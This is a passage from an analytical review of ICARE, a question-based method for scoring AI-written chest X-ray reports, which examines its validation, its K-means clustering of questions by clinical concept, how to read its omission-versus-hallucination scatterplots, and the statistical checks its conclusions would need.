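The four options make the problem worse, because ICARE doesn't require one of them to be "not mentioned". An agent whose report doesn't answer a question may have to choose between four lobes of the lung. Scialom and colleagues considered it crucial that their answering model could mark a question as unanswerable, and *ReportQA* adds the option "Insufficient information" to discourage guessing. Adding this option to ICARE would distinguish missing information from contradictions and make lucky guesses rarer.

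Another solution is to compare how confident the agents are in their answers. Manakul and colleagues record the probability that the model gives to each option and measure the distance between the two sets of probabilities. One of their measures, total variation, adds up the differences across the four options and halves the sum. Suppose the agent with the reference report gives "right upper lobe" 98% and shares the remaining 2% equally among the other options. If the generated report doesn't give the location and its agent gives each lobe 25%, the distance is 0.73. If the generated report places the granuloma in the left lower lobe and its agent gives that option 98%, the distance is 0.97. ICARE would score both cases simply as disagreements.

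When a report omits a finding, answering a question about it doesn't always require a guess, because many of ICARE's questions ask what the report mentions. One published example is "Does the report indicate pneumothorax as a finding?" The answer is "no" whether the report denies a pneumothorax or never mentions one, so the answer doesn't distinguish a denial from an omission.

This limitation also affects a future use that Dua and colleagues suggest, in which a hospital would monitor a model without reference reports by tracking how many standard questions its reports can answer. This would need an "unanswerable" option, and it would detect only when a report doesn't mention a topic, because a false "no pleural effusion" still answers the question about effusion.

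### What clinicians thought of the questions and scores

Dua and colleagues tested ICARE in four ways. To check the questions, they drew 100 at random and had three clinicians from a group of six judge whether each was appropriate for a chest X-ray and answerable from a typical chest X-ray report. The clinicians said yes in 246 of 300 judgments (82%), and all three agreed on most questions. This is reasonable evidence that the questions are sensible, but it doesn't show that they cover the most important findings, since 100 sensible questions about heart size would also have passed.

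Six board-certified clinicians looked at 154 chest X-rays, each with two AI-generated reports, and either chose the report that described the image better or answered "Can't say". Three clinicians judged each pair. They often chose "Can't say" when the two reports had similar ICARE-AVG scores, and increasingly preferred the higher-scoring report as the gap grew. They seldom preferred the lower-scoring report, whatever the gap.

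Dua and colleagues also compared ICARE with older scoring methods. They coded each of 459 clinician responses as +1 for the first report, −1 for the second and 0 for "Can't say", coded each method's preferences the same way, and calculated the correlation between the two. ICARE had the highest correlation with the clinicians' preferences, and most of the other methods had a weak or negative one. The 459 responses cover only 154 pairs of reports, so they are weaker evidence than 459 separate comparisons would be.

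The bigger limitation is that the preference study tested only ICARE-AVG. It shows that a report with a higher average is usually better, but not that a low ICARE-GT means omissions or that a low ICARE-GEN means hallucinations. Those two claims are what make ICARE more useful than a single score. To test them, clinicians would have to count the omissions and unsupported statements in each report separately, and researchers would have to check whether reports with lower ICARE-GT have more omissions and reports with lower ICARE-GEN have more unsupported statements.

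Research on news summaries provides some evidence for the two-way approach. Scialom and colleagues compared the two halves of their method with human ratings. Scores based on questions from the summary correlated better with ratings of factual consistency (0.47, compared with 0.31 for questions from the article), and scores based on questions from the article correlated better with ratings of relevance (0.38, compared with 0.22). So the two directions measured different things, though neither correlation was strong and a news summary is a much looser text than a radiology report.

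All of the validation comes from the group that built ICARE. Two later comparisons of scoring methods, by Lu and colleagues and by Corbière and colleagues, did not include it.

### Deleting words and repeating the test

In the third test, Dua and colleagues deleted words at random from the reports and recalculated the scores. ICARE scores for all three models fell steadily with more deletions, which is the least a useful score should do. But these deletions leave broken sentences, whereas a model that misses an effusion writes a fluent report without it. A harder test would delete one whole finding from a report and check that ICARE-GT fell while ICARE-GEN stayed about the same, then add one false finding and check for the reverse.

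Finally, because language models can write different questions each time, Dua and colleagues tested the stability of the scores by repeating the procedure with different random seeds. The standard deviation was below 1% for a whole dataset but much larger for single reports. It was at most 15 points out of 100 for over 85% of reports and above 20 points for fewer than 6%. Reports that scored above 80 or below 20 had the most stable scores.

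This is roughly the variation expected from asking a dozen questions. If the true agreement for a report is 60%, 12 randomly chosen questions give a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4/12), or about 14 points. A single report that scores 60 can't be distinguished from one that scores 75, so ICARE is too imprecise to determine whether a particular draft is safe to sign. It's much better suited to comparing models over hundreds of reports.

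Stability also doesn't rule out errors that ICARE makes every time. The same language model writes, filters and answers the questions for both reports, so if it consistently misreads a phrase, both agents will misread it the same way and agree.

### Omissions outweighed inventions for all three models

ICARE-GT was lower than ICARE-GEN for all three models, so Dua and colleagues conclude that the models were more likely to leave out findings than to add unsupported ones. MAIRA-2 had the highest score on all three measures, followed by the baseline trained on both collections. A large majority of reports scored high for every model, but ICARE-GT varied more from report to report than ICARE-GEN. Dua and colleagues also grouped the questions by clinical concept to see which subjects caused the disagreements.

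Two other methods give the same result for MAIRA-2. With RadFact, Bannur and colleagues measured a precision of 71% and a recall of 68% on IU X-ray, so the model omitted slightly more than it invented, relative to the length of the reports. Corbière and colleagues scored it on 590 IU X-ray studies, apparently the same ones that Dua and colleagues used, and counted 0.28 missed significant findings and 0.09 unsupported findings per report. The three methods work quite differently, so their agreement is reassuring, but all of them use a language model as the judge and the radiologist's report as the standard.

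The pattern doesn't hold for every model. In the same comparison by Corbière and colleagues, nine of the ten models missed more significant findings than they invented, but the largest version of MedGemma missed 0.36 per report and invented 0.57. The smaller version that Lim and colleagues tested in Seoul also reported many findings that weren't there. Dua and colleagues tested only three models, two of them closely related, so they could easily have missed such an exception.

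High scores on IU X-ray are also less impressive than they sound, since most of its X-rays are normal. Corbière and colleagues scored a fixed template that describes every patient as normal. It made 0.381 significant errors per report, and MAIRA-2, the best of the ten models, made 0.369, a difference that could be chance. On MIMIC-CXR, where the patients are sicker, MAIRA-2 made 2.28 errors per report and the template 2.53. ICARE should penalize such a template more heavily than an ordinary score would, because its filter removes the questions that "normal" answers correctly. Running ICARE on the template would give a better baseline than zero, because it would show how high a model can score without using the image.

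All three models, and Llama 3.1, the language model that did the grading, date from 2024 or earlier. The result is therefore good evidence about that generation of report-writing models on mostly normal chest X-rays, but weak evidence about current ones. The comparison would have to be run again to find out whether a newer model tends to omit or invent findings.

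## Grouping the questions by clinical concept and reading the result

An average over thousands of questions can hide a failure on a rare finding. Suppose a model's reports agree with the reference reports on 95% of 900 questions about common subjects, such as heart size, but on only 40% of 100 questions about rarer findings. The overall score is 89.5%. If the model got every rare question wrong, the score would fall only to 85.5%. A drop from 95% to about 91% on the common questions alone would lower it by the same amount.

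ICARE's questions are at least this lopsided. For the baseline trained only on MIMIC-CXR (the MIMIC-only baseline), 36% of the questions from the reference reports are about pneumothorax, pleural effusion or the general state of the lungs. Only 1.8% are about calcified granulomas, so a model that never mentioned a granuloma would lose at most 1.8 points of ICARE-GT. Dua and colleagues therefore sorted the questions into 20 clusters by subject and calculated both scores for each cluster.

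### Turning questions into vectors

A program can't sort questions by subject by matching words alone, because "Is there fluid around the lung?" and "Does the report describe a pleural effusion?" have almost no words in common. Dua and colleagues first converted each question into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers (a vector) that represents the text. A good embedding model gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors, so the distance between two vectors is a rough measure of how different the texts are in meaning.

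The embedding model was MedCPT, which specializes in medical text. Jin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *MedCPT*, describe how they trained it on 255 million pairs from PubMed, the US government's index of medical papers. Each pair consists of a search and an article that somebody clicked on after making it. MedCPT turns the search into a vector E(q) and the article into a vector E(d), then multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. A larger total means that the article is more relevant. For each search, training tries to reduce this loss:

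loss = −log [ exp(E(q)·E(d)) / Σ exp(E(q)·E(dₘ)) ]

The sum includes the clicked article and the articles that belong to other searches in the same training batch. If the clicked article scores 2 and two others score 0, the fraction is 7.39/9.39, or 79%, and the loss is 0.24. Training pushes the fraction towards 100% by moving the search closer to the clicked article and away from the others. Searches that lead people to the same articles should therefore get similar vectors, even if they use different words.

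Jin and colleagues tested this on pairs of sentences with known similarity ratings. MedCPT's similarity scores correlated with the ratings at 0.89 for biomedical sentences and 0.77 for clinical ones, which are closer to the language of radiology reports. That is good enough for sorting questions into broad subjects, but MedCPT is less reliable on fine distinctions. For example, a search for the gene MAP3K3 also returns articles that mention only MAP3K7. They also warn that the similarity scores are not explainable, so the vectors can't be used to explain why two questions ended up in the same cluster.

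### Sorting the vectors with K-means

K-means divides a set of points into K groups, where the user chooses K. Dua and colleagues chose 20. The algorithm tries to minimize the total squared distance between each point and the centre of its group:

W = Σⱼ Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − μⱼ‖²

Here xᵢ is the vector for question i, and μⱼ is the centre of cluster j, meaning the average of all the vectors in it. The inner sum covers the questions in one cluster, and the outer sum covers the 20 clusters. The steps are simple:

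1. Place K centres somewhere among the points.
2. Assign each point to the nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average of the points assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

W never rises from one step to the next, so the algorithm always stops, but it can stop at a poor grouping. An invented example has four questions, each represented by a vector of two numbers. The first number mostly reflects the subject, and the second reflects the type of question.

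| Question | Vector |
|---|---|
| Is there a pleural effusion? | (1, 1) |
| Which side is the effusion on? | (1, 3) |
| Is the heart enlarged? | (5, 1) |
| How large is the heart? | (5, 3) |

If K is 2 and the centres start on the two yes-or-no questions, the algorithm puts the effusion questions in one cluster and the heart questions in the other, and W is 4. If the centres start on the two effusion questions, it puts the yes-or-no questions in one cluster and the requests for detail in the other. Every point is then nearest to its own centre, so the algorithm stops, although W is 16.

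The usual precaution is to run K-means from several starting positions and keep the result with the lowest W, according to *k-means*, a teaching page from the Swiss technical university EPFL. Dua and colleagues don't report how many starts they used. According to the same page, K-means works best on round clusters of similar size and can merge a small, dense cluster into a larger one. K-means returns K clusters even when the data have no real groups, so getting 20 clusters isn't evidence of 20 distinct subjects.

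In EPFL's example, K-means sorted 10,000 handwritten digits into ten clusters without labels. Some clusters consisted almost entirely of one digit, but the 1s fell mainly into two clusters, and the 4s, 7s and 9s were mixed in another two. The ICARE clusters have similar problems.

### The 20 clusters

Dua and colleagues clustered the questions from all models and runs together, so each cluster covers the same subject for every model. They then had Llama 3.1 70B name each cluster based on only five of its questions. If a fifth of a cluster's questions concerned some other subject, there would be about a one in three chance (0.8⁵) that none of the five did, and the name would not reflect that subject.

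The table lists the clusters and the number of questions in each. The reference column gives the counts for the MIMIC-only baseline. The counts for the other two models are within 10% of these, as expected, since all three models wrote reports on the same scans. "Both collections" refers to the baseline trained on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert Plus.

| No. | Cluster name | From reference reports | From MIMIC-only baseline | From baseline with both collections | From MAIRA-2 |
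|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lung condition | 23,581 | 22,206 | 21,774 | 45,365 |
| 1 | Thoracic spine degeneration | 7,227 | 589 | 639 | 2,759 |
| 2 | Pleural fluid | 2,896 | 9,140 | 15,821 | 2,801 |
| 3 | Diaphragm position | 4,775 | 1,443 | 1,582 | 4,122 |
| 4 | Pulmonary vascular condition | 6,723 | 2,589 | 2,972 | 1,181 |
| 5 | Heart size | 14,375 | 8,215 | 11,966 | 3,816 |
| 6 | Lung opacity and infiltrates | 7,699 | 2,676 | 2,361 | 2,391 |
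| 7 | Pleural effusion | 20,562 | 16,187 | 30,311 | 44,212 |
| 8 | Additional findings | 8,258 | 2,530 | 1,776 | 6,323 |
| 9 | Aortic condition | 3,383 | 798 | 976 | 1,300 |
| 10 | Pneumothorax | 19,593 | 17,326 | 22,202 | 42,859 |
| 11 | Surgical clip location | 482 | 1,068 | 443 | 386 |
| 12 | Lung lobe abnormality | 4,679 | 1,541 | 1,321 | 2,916 |
| 13 | Calcified granuloma location | 3,159 | 74 | 267 | 2,393 |
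| 14 | Cardiac and mediastinal contours | 6,184 | 4,172 | 5,860 | 1,688 |
| 15 | Bones | 7,891 | 18,546 | 8,745 | 3,319 |
| 16 | Focal airspace opacity | 13,452 | 4,117 | 7,917 | 4,570 |
| 17 | Lung clearness | 2,421 | 5,479 | 1,075 | 2,339 |
| 18 | Lung volume | 8,244 | 4,677 | 3,903 | 5,328 |
| 19 | Heart abnormality | 10,763 | 5,266 | 5,130 | 7,467 |

The paper's table of question counts numbers the clusters from 0 to 19, but its table of names has no numbers, so matching names to numbers assumes that both tables list the clusters in the same order. The cluster sizes support this assumption. If the names were off by one, pneumothorax, which most chest X-ray reports mention, would have only 482 questions, while the aorta would have 19,593. Two clusters of similar size could still be swapped, so anyone citing a cluster by number should check it against the key in the paper's scatterplot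 figure.

Several clusters overlap. "Pleural fluid" and "pleural effusion" are the same finding, split in two like the handwritten 1s. Heart size overlaps with heart abnormality, and lung opacity with focal airspace opacity. "Additional findings" isn't a clinical concept. Its sample question, "Are there any other findings mentioned in the report?", could refer to any finding, so K-means probably grouped these questions by their form, as in the invented example.

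### Reading the scatterplot

The scores for a cluster use the same formula as before, but count only the questions in that cluster. Dua and colleagues drew one scatterplot for each model, with a point for each cluster. ICARE-GEN runs along the horizontal axis and ICARE-GT up the vertical axis, and a larger point means more questions. On the diagonal the two scores are equal. These invented clusters show how to read the positions:

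| Invented cluster | ICARE-GEN | ICARE-GT | Position | Likely main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart size | 93% | 91% | Top right, near the diagonal | Few errors |
| Granulomas | 85% | 40% | Far below the diagonal | Omission |
| Medical devices | 45% | 88% | Far above the diagonal | Hallucination |
| Rib fractures | 42% | 38% | Bottom left, near the diagonal | Both kinds, or wrong details |

Clusters below the diagonal have a lower score on ICARE-GT than on ICARE-GEN, which suggests omission. Clusters above it have a lower score on ICARE-GEN, which suggests hallucination. A position close to the diagonal means only that the two kinds of error are about equally common. In the invented rib-fracture cluster they are almost equally common, but the model is still wrong more often than right.

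The plot can't separate silent omissions from false denials, since both mainly lower ICARE-GT. Most points normally lie somewhat below the diagonal, since all three models had a lower ICARE-GT than ICARE-GEN overall. A cluster stands out only if the gap between its two scores is much larger than the model's usual gap.

### An error in the paper's description of the plot

In both its main text and figure caption, the paper describes clusters below the diagonal as having a higher ICARE-GT than ICARE-GEN, and calls their errors omission-dominated. But if ICARE-GT is on the vertical axis, as the paper states, then ICARE-GT must be the lower score in those clusters. For example, a cluster with an ICARE-GEN of 85% and an ICARE-GT of 40% is below the diagonal.

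The simplest explanation is that Dua and colleagues reversed the two scores in one clause and repeated the mistake in the caption. Their reading of the plot, that omissions dominate below the diagonal, is correct. Elsewhere, including in their main result, they take a lower ICARE-GT as the sign of omission. If the sentence were right and the axes were reversed instead, a cluster below the diagonal would have a high ICARE-GT and a low ICARE-GEN, which is the pattern for hallucination in the rest of the paper. The paper would then have mislabelled both the axes and the errors.

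Because of this mistake, a developer who copies the rule without checking the axes would treat a higher ICARE-GT as a sign of omission. The developer would get every diagnosis backwards, and might train a model that already invents findings to invent even more.

### Where the models failed

Clusters on common subjects, such as pleural effusion and heart size, lay near the top right of the plots for all three models, while several smaller clusters scored lower on both axes. Dua and colleagues published the cluster scores only as points on the plots, so it's hard to say exactly how large the gaps are.

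The clearest omissions were in clusters 12 (lung lobe abnormality) and 13 (calcified granuloma location). The main text reports this for both baselines, but the caption lists both clusters for the MIMIC-only baseline and only cluster 12 for the baseline with both collections, so the evidence on granulomas is weaker for the second model. The two clusters may also partly reflect one problem, because a question such as "Which lobe contains the granuloma?" could go into either, and a model that never mentions granulomas might lose points in both.

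MAIRA-2's points were closer together and nearer the diagonal, which Dua and colleagues interpret as greater clinical fidelity. That conclusion is reasonable for these three models because MAIRA-2 also had the highest overall scores, though balance alone wouldn't justify it.

Dua and colleagues argue that the small, low-scoring clusters matter less clinically because they contain few questions. This is the weakest part of their interpretation, because the number of questions depends on how often radiologists mention a subject and has little to do with how dangerous the finding is. Pneumothorax has one of the largest clusters mainly because radiologists so often report its absence. A rare but urgent finding, such as free air in the abdomen, could have a tiny cluster or share one with unrelated questions. Missing an old granuloma is usually harmless for medical reasons, whatever the size of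 its cluster.

Calcified granulomas aren't rare in the test data. *Automatic Medical Report Generation* (2024), a review of methods and datasets, lists them among the ten most frequent disease tags in IU X-ray. The baselines may have missed them because their training data came from different patients. Fan and colleagues describe MIMIC-CXR as a collection from a Boston emergency department, whereas IU X-ray comes from a network of care providers in Indiana. Histoplasmosis, a fungal infection common in Indiana that often leaves calcified granulomas, may be part of the reason.

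The two collections also differ in how often support devices, such as tubes and lines, appear. *Multi-modal Understanding and Generation for Medical Images and Text via Vision-Language Pre-Training* (2021) ran the same labelling program on both and found that support devices were the most common label in MIMIC-CXR, at 13.4%, and the least common in the Indiana data, at 1.1%. So a cluster can reveal a systematic error specific to one hospital's patients, and the same model might have no unusual gap for granulomas in Boston.

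### Question counts as a second signal

The number of questions in a cluster gives some independent evidence about the same errors. If radiologists often write about a subject and a model rarely does, the reference reports will produce many questions about it and the generated reports few. Here are three of the largest imbalances for the MIMIC-only baseline, with each count also shown as a share of all questions from the same source.

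| Cluster | From reference reports | From generated reports |
|---|---|---|
| Calcified granuloma location | 3,159 (1.8%) | 74 (0.06%) |
| Thoracic spine degeneration | 7,227 (4.1%) | 589 (0.5%) |
| Bones | 7,891 (4.5%) | 18,546 (14.4%) |

The shares are a fairer comparison than the raw counts because this model's reports produced 128,639 questions, compared with 176,347 from the reference reports. These totals are about 25 times the numbers that passed the filter in a single run (5,271 and 7,008), so the table probably pools the filtered questions from about 25 runs on the same 590 scans. One run would then have produced about three questions on granulomas from the generated reports and about 125 from the reference reports.

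A gap this large for granulomas strongly suggests that the model omits them, since reports that don't mention granulomas will produce almost no questions about them. The filter probably doesn't explain the gap, because it should be hard to guess which lobe contains a granuloma without reading the report.

The small count also makes the cluster's position on the plot less certain. The baseline's ICARE-GEN for granulomas is based on 74 questions, some of which may come from the same few reports, so the sampling error could be large. K-means may also have put some questions in the wrong cluster. A model that never mentioned granulomas would have no ICARE-GEN for the cluster and couldn't appear on the plot, so the question counts would be better evidence of that omission.

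The baseline rarely writes about wear in the thoracic spine, perhaps because its training reports rarely did. *Automatic structuring of radiology reports with on-premise open-source large language models* found degenerative bone changes in 7% of 202 reports sampled from MIMIC-CXR, compared with 41% of 197 German-language reports from a university hospital. It found aortic calcification in 8% and 33%, respectively. The baseline has a similar shortage of questions about the aorta (798, compared with 3,383). Differences this large probably reflect reporting habits as well as differences between patients.

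The count can't show whether the missing statements mattered. Spinal wear is common in older people and seldom affects the treatment of a cough or chest pain. The clinicians who reviewed ICARE's questions endorsed those about the thoracic spine and calcified granulomas less than those about effusions, lung opacities and heart size. They judged whether a question suited a chest X-ray report, not how important the finding was, but their answers suggest that some of the largest gaps are in subjects that radiologists treat as optional.

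The baseline's reports produced more than twice as many questions about bones as the radiologists' reports did. The difference is more likely to come from a stock sentence such as "The bones are unremarkable", which the model adds to many reports and which is often true, than from hallucination. The agent has to write 40 questions however short the report is, so it can write many of them from a single sentence.

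The score can be misleading when the reference report is incomplete. For example, if the radiologist didn't mention the bones, the agent with the reference report may guess wrongly, and the cluster will then look dominated by hallucinations even if the model described the bones accurately.

Together, the two skeletal clusters contain 15,118 questions from the reference reports and 19,135 from the generated ones. The baseline's reports cover the skeleton often, but probably in general terms, where radiologists would describe particular changes in the spine. The pleural fluid cluster alone has three times as many generated questions as reference questions, but adding the pleural effusion cluster brings the totals to 25,327 and 23,458, which is almost balanced. Combining overlapping clusters before comparing counts avoids mistaking a difference in wording for a hallucination.

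The counts also make MAIRA-2 look less balanced than its scatterplot does. It has far more granuloma questions (2,393) than either baseline, but general lung condition, pleural effusion and pneumothorax account for 71% of all the questions from its reports, compared with 36% for the reference reports. It has only 3,816 questions about heart size, while the reference reports have about 14,400. MAIRA-2 may be leaving out the heart more often than radiologists do. It may also write short reports in which a few standard sentences supply most of the 40 questions, leaving fewer for everything else. A developer could check by counting how many MAIRA-2 reports mention the heart.

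## Testing whether a group's pattern is real

The granuloma cluster looks like the clearest omission in the ICARE results, but the MIMIC-only baseline's ICARE-GEN score for it depends on just 74 questions. Before retraining a model because of this one cluster, a developer should rule out several other explanations for its position on the scatterplot. Dua and colleagues made few of the necessary checks on the clusters themselves.

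| How a cluster can mislead | Check that would settle it | In the ICARE paper? |
|---|---|---|
| Too few questions or reports | Resample by report | Not for clusters, only repeated runs for the whole dataset and for single reports |
| The two reports produce different mixes of questions | Compare the scores within clusters, or reweight them | Partly: the plots show each cluster, but the main conclusion uses pooled scores |
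| Arbitrary boundaries | Repeat with other cluster numbers, starting points and embeddings | Not reported |
| Small size mistaken for low importance | Weight errors by severity | No |
| Low scores with some cause other than the supposed error | Plant known errors and look for them | No, only random deletion of words |

### Too few questions from too few reports

If the 74 questions were independent and the agents agreed on half of them, the standard error would be √(0.5 × 0.5/74), or 5.8 points. The 95% confidence interval would extend 1.96 standard errors, or about 11 points, either side of 50%. That is wide, but it would still distinguish a score of 50% from one of 85%.

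The questions are probably not independent, because the published counts appear to pool about 25 runs on the same scans. If the baseline invented a granuloma on one scan, 25 runs could produce 25 questions about that one mistake.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing the cultural values of language models, gives the formula as 1 + ρ(m − 1). Here m is the average number of questions per report, and ρ is the correlation between results for questions about the same report. The correlation is 0 if those results are no more alike than results from different reports, and 1 if they are always the same. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent questions.

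The table applies this to the baseline's granuloma questions, with agreement again at 50%. The paper doesn't give the number of reports or ρ, so both values are assumptions, with ρ set to 0.5.

| Source of the questions | Questions | Reports (assumed) | Interval if independent | Interval allowing for shared reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated reports | 74 | 10 | ±11 points | ±23 points |
| Reference reports | 3,159 | 60 | ±2 points | ±9 points |

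The correction matters more for the larger set, whose interval becomes five times as wide. Further runs would hardly help, because with 60 reports and a ρ of 0.5, even an unlimited number of questions would be equivalent to only 120 independent ones. A much narrower interval requires more scans.

Grouped questions can also increase the standard error in ordinary tests of language models. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) examined DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. On RACE-H, which has only about three questions per passage, the standard error rose by 10%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

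A developer with the question-level data could avoid guessing ρ by resampling whole reports, a form of the method called the bootstrap:

1. Draw 590 reports at random from the 590, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Take every question about each drawn report, from every run and in both directions.
3. Recalculate ICARE-GT, ICARE-GEN and the gap between them for each cluster.
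4. Repeat this several thousand times and keep the middle 95% of the gaps.

Resampling whole patients makes all the questions about one patient enter or leave the calculation together. If a cluster's gap ranges from 12 to 48 points, it is probably real, but a range of −5 to 50 includes zero, so the gap could be chance. The Python library in *evalci* (2026) resamples whole groups this way.

The bootstrap is unreliable when there are very few reports, and there are probably very few in which the baseline invented or correctly reported a granuloma. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 small test sets with known true scores and found that both the usual formula and the bootstrap gave intervals that were too narrow. For example, if the agents agreed on three questions out of three, the usual formula would give 100% plus or minus zero, while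 the Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions, would give 44% to 100%.

For grouped questions, Bowyer and colleagues found only one method that worked at every size they tried, a Bayesian model that gives each group its own success rate and estimates how much the rates vary. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that the simpler corrections need about 50 groups. With 11 to 20 groups, a test meant to have a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of 8% to 12%. If only a handful of generated reports mention granulomas, it would be better to publish no ICARE-GEN for that cluster and rely on the question counts.

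The stability test by Dua and colleagues doesn't address any of this, because it measures only how much the scores change when Llama writes new questions about the same 590 scans. Scores on another 590 patients could differ by much more.

Looking at many clusters at once also turns up some unusual gaps by chance. Twenty clusters and three models give 60 gaps, and about three of them would fall outside a 95% range even if none reflected a real pattern. Chance is a poor explanation for the granuloma gap, because the baseline's reports produced so few questions about granulomas, but it is harder to rule out for less extreme clusters.

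The Bonferroni correction, the strictest in common use, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. *ReXamine-Global* (Banerjee, Saenz and colleagues, 2024), a study of scoring methods for radiology reports, used it for 42 comparisons, which lowered the threshold to about 0.1%. ICARE's 60 comparisons would lower it to 0.08%, which a small cluster would rarely pass. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged clusters. It seems more suitable for a screening tool, since a developer will read the flagged questions anyway.

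### Routine questions can create a gap

Three routine clusters (general lung condition, pleural effusion and pneumothorax) make up a much larger share of the questions from MAIRA-2's reports than of those from the reference reports. If agents agree more often on routine subjects, this difference alone raises ICARE-GEN above ICARE-GT.

Suppose the agents agree on 95% of the questions in the three routine clusters and on 70% of all the others, whichever report the questions come from. No cluster would then lean towards omission or hallucination, but MAIRA-2's ICARE-GEN would still be about 88% and its ICARE-GT about 79%. The gap equals the 25-point difference in agreement multiplied by the difference between the two reports' shares of routine questions, so it can be calculated for each model from the published question counts.

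| Model | Share of generated questions in the three clusters | Share of reference questions | Gap due to the mixture alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-only baseline | 43% | 36% | 2 points |
| Baseline with both collections | 51% | 36% | 4 points |
| MAIRA-2 | 71% | 36% | 9 points |

The agreement rates are invented, but the paper's plots show higher agreement on the large, common clusters. MAIRA-2 is the most susceptible to this effect, and its clusters are closer to the diagonal than the other two models' clusters, as one would expect if much of its overall gap came from the mixture. The effect is probably too small to explain the baselines' gaps, unless their agreement on rare subjects is far below 70%.

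So concluding that omissions outnumber hallucinations requires a comparison within clusters. The simplest way is to recalculate ICARE-GEN by averaging the cluster scores, weighting each cluster by its share of the questions from the reference reports. Demographers make a similar adjustment when comparing death rates in countries with different age structures. In the invented example, MAIRA-2's ICARE-GEN would fall to 79% and the gap would disappear. Dua and colleagues could do this with the data behind their plots, but they published neither the cluster scores nor a reweighted total.

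The correction depends on how well the clusters group similar questions. Most of the lung-condition questions from MAIRA-2's reports might ask whether the lungs are clear, while those from the reference reports ask about particular abnormalities, and the two sets would still count as the same subject. Corbière and colleagues counted three times as many missed findings as invented ones without using ICARE's questions, which suggests that the conclusion will still hold for MAIRA-2.

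### Would other boundaries give the same result?

K-means must assign every question to a cluster, and some of the resulting boundaries are hard to defend. A radiologist would see no difference between the paper's sample questions for the lung-condition and lung-clearness clusters. The first asks whether the lungs are clear of any conditions, and the second asks whether the report mentions the lungs being clear and free of abnormalities.

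As with the two pleural clusters, splitting the lung questions into two clusters makes the MIMIC-only baseline appear to hallucinate. Its reports produced more than twice as many questions about lung clearness as the reference reports did, but when the two lung clusters are combined, the totals are close, at 27,685 and 26,002.

One test is to repeat the clustering with different starting points, with 10, 15, 30 and 40 clusters, and with an embedding model other than MedCPT. For each original cluster, the researcher finds the most similar new cluster and divides the number of questions they share by the number of distinct questions in the two combined. If a granuloma cluster of 100 questions shares 80 with a new cluster of 120, the overlap is 80/140, or 57%. A cluster probably reflects a real subject if it keeps most of its members in every version, but is probably an accident of the algorithm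 if it loses them when the starting points change.

Low overlap isn't always bad. With 40 clusters, granulomas might split into questions about their presence and questions about their location, and both groups might still lie far below the diagonal. The developer mainly needs to know whether the same problem still appears, and so should also report the gap between ICARE-GT and ICARE-GEN for each grouping. Dua and colleagues describe only one grouping, with 20 clusters, and don't explain why they chose that number.

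Research on image classifiers has faced the same difficulty. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) describes slice discovery, which searches for groups of scans, not defined in advance, on which a model performs poorly. It usually converts the scans to vectors, clusters them and ranks the clusters by the model's performance. ICARE's analysis does much the same with questions instead of scans.

A group can be misleading even when the model really does perform poorly on it. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) cites a finding by Johnson and colleagues that models which do badly on a discovered group often don't do badly on the full set of examples of the same concept. Suppose there are 100 questions about granulomas, and K-means puts 60 in the granuloma cluster and 40 in the lung-lobe cluster. If the agents agree on 24 of the first 60 and 36 of the other 40, agreement is 40% in the granuloma cluster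 but 60% across all granuloma questions.

This could easily happen in ICARE. The granuloma cluster's full name is "Calcified Granuloma Location", and its sample question asks where the granulomas are. A model that mentions granulomas but gets the lobe wrong would do badly on such questions, and simpler questions about whether the report mentions a granuloma may be in another cluster. The developer can treat the cluster as a hypothesis and test it by using a language model or a keyword search to collect every question about granulomas, whichever cluster it is in, and then recalculating both scores.

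It would also be better to find the weak clusters on one half of the scans and measure them on the other. The worst of 20 clusters usually looks worse than it is, because picking the worst favours clusters whose error rates were raised by chance. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) also looks for weak groups in a separate validation set, but because models make few revealing mistakes on their training data. It requires a group to be coherent enough to interpret and to have a higher error rate than the whole population.

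ICARE's "additional findings" cluster would probably fail that requirement. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) warns that discovered groups in medical imaging may be "clinically opaque", and its method ties each group to features people can interpret. For ICARE, a clinician could read 50 random questions from each cluster and judge whether they fit its name. The clinicians who reviewed ICARE's questions did not check this.

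### Small clusters can contain urgent findings

The number of questions in a cluster is a poor guide to which cluster a developer should fix first, because a rare finding such as free air in the abdomen can mean a perforated bowel that needs surgery within hours.

The obvious solution is to weight errors by severity. Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation*, tested a formula of this kind:

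Score = M / (M + 2S + 0.5I)

M is the number of findings on which the two reports match, S is the number of clinically significant errors, and I is the number of insignificant errors. A report with eight matched findings and one significant error scores 8/10, or 80%. A report with eight matched findings and four insignificant errors gets the same score.

A ratio of four to one may be too small for rare emergencies. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 50 have an old granuloma and three have free air in the abdomen. A model misses 30 of the granulomas and two cases of free air. With these weights, the granulomas contribute 15 points of error and the free air only four, so the developer would fix the granulomas first. Free air would come first only if missing it counted more than 15 times as much as missing a granuloma. Most doctors would probably accept a much larger ratio than that,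 but somebody has to choose one, and the choice will determine which errors are fixed first.

Leaving the weighting to a language model seems risky. Bologna and colleagues asked two models to calculate the formula themselves, then used Kendall's tau to compare the scores with radiologists' judgments on two sets of reports. Tau is 1 if two rankings put every pair of reports in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. On the chest X-ray set, GPT-4.1 mini reached 0.08 with the formula and 0.37 when it gave an overall accuracy score instead. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 0.21 and 0.36. The formula also did worse on the second set, which covered many body parts, but by a smaller margin.

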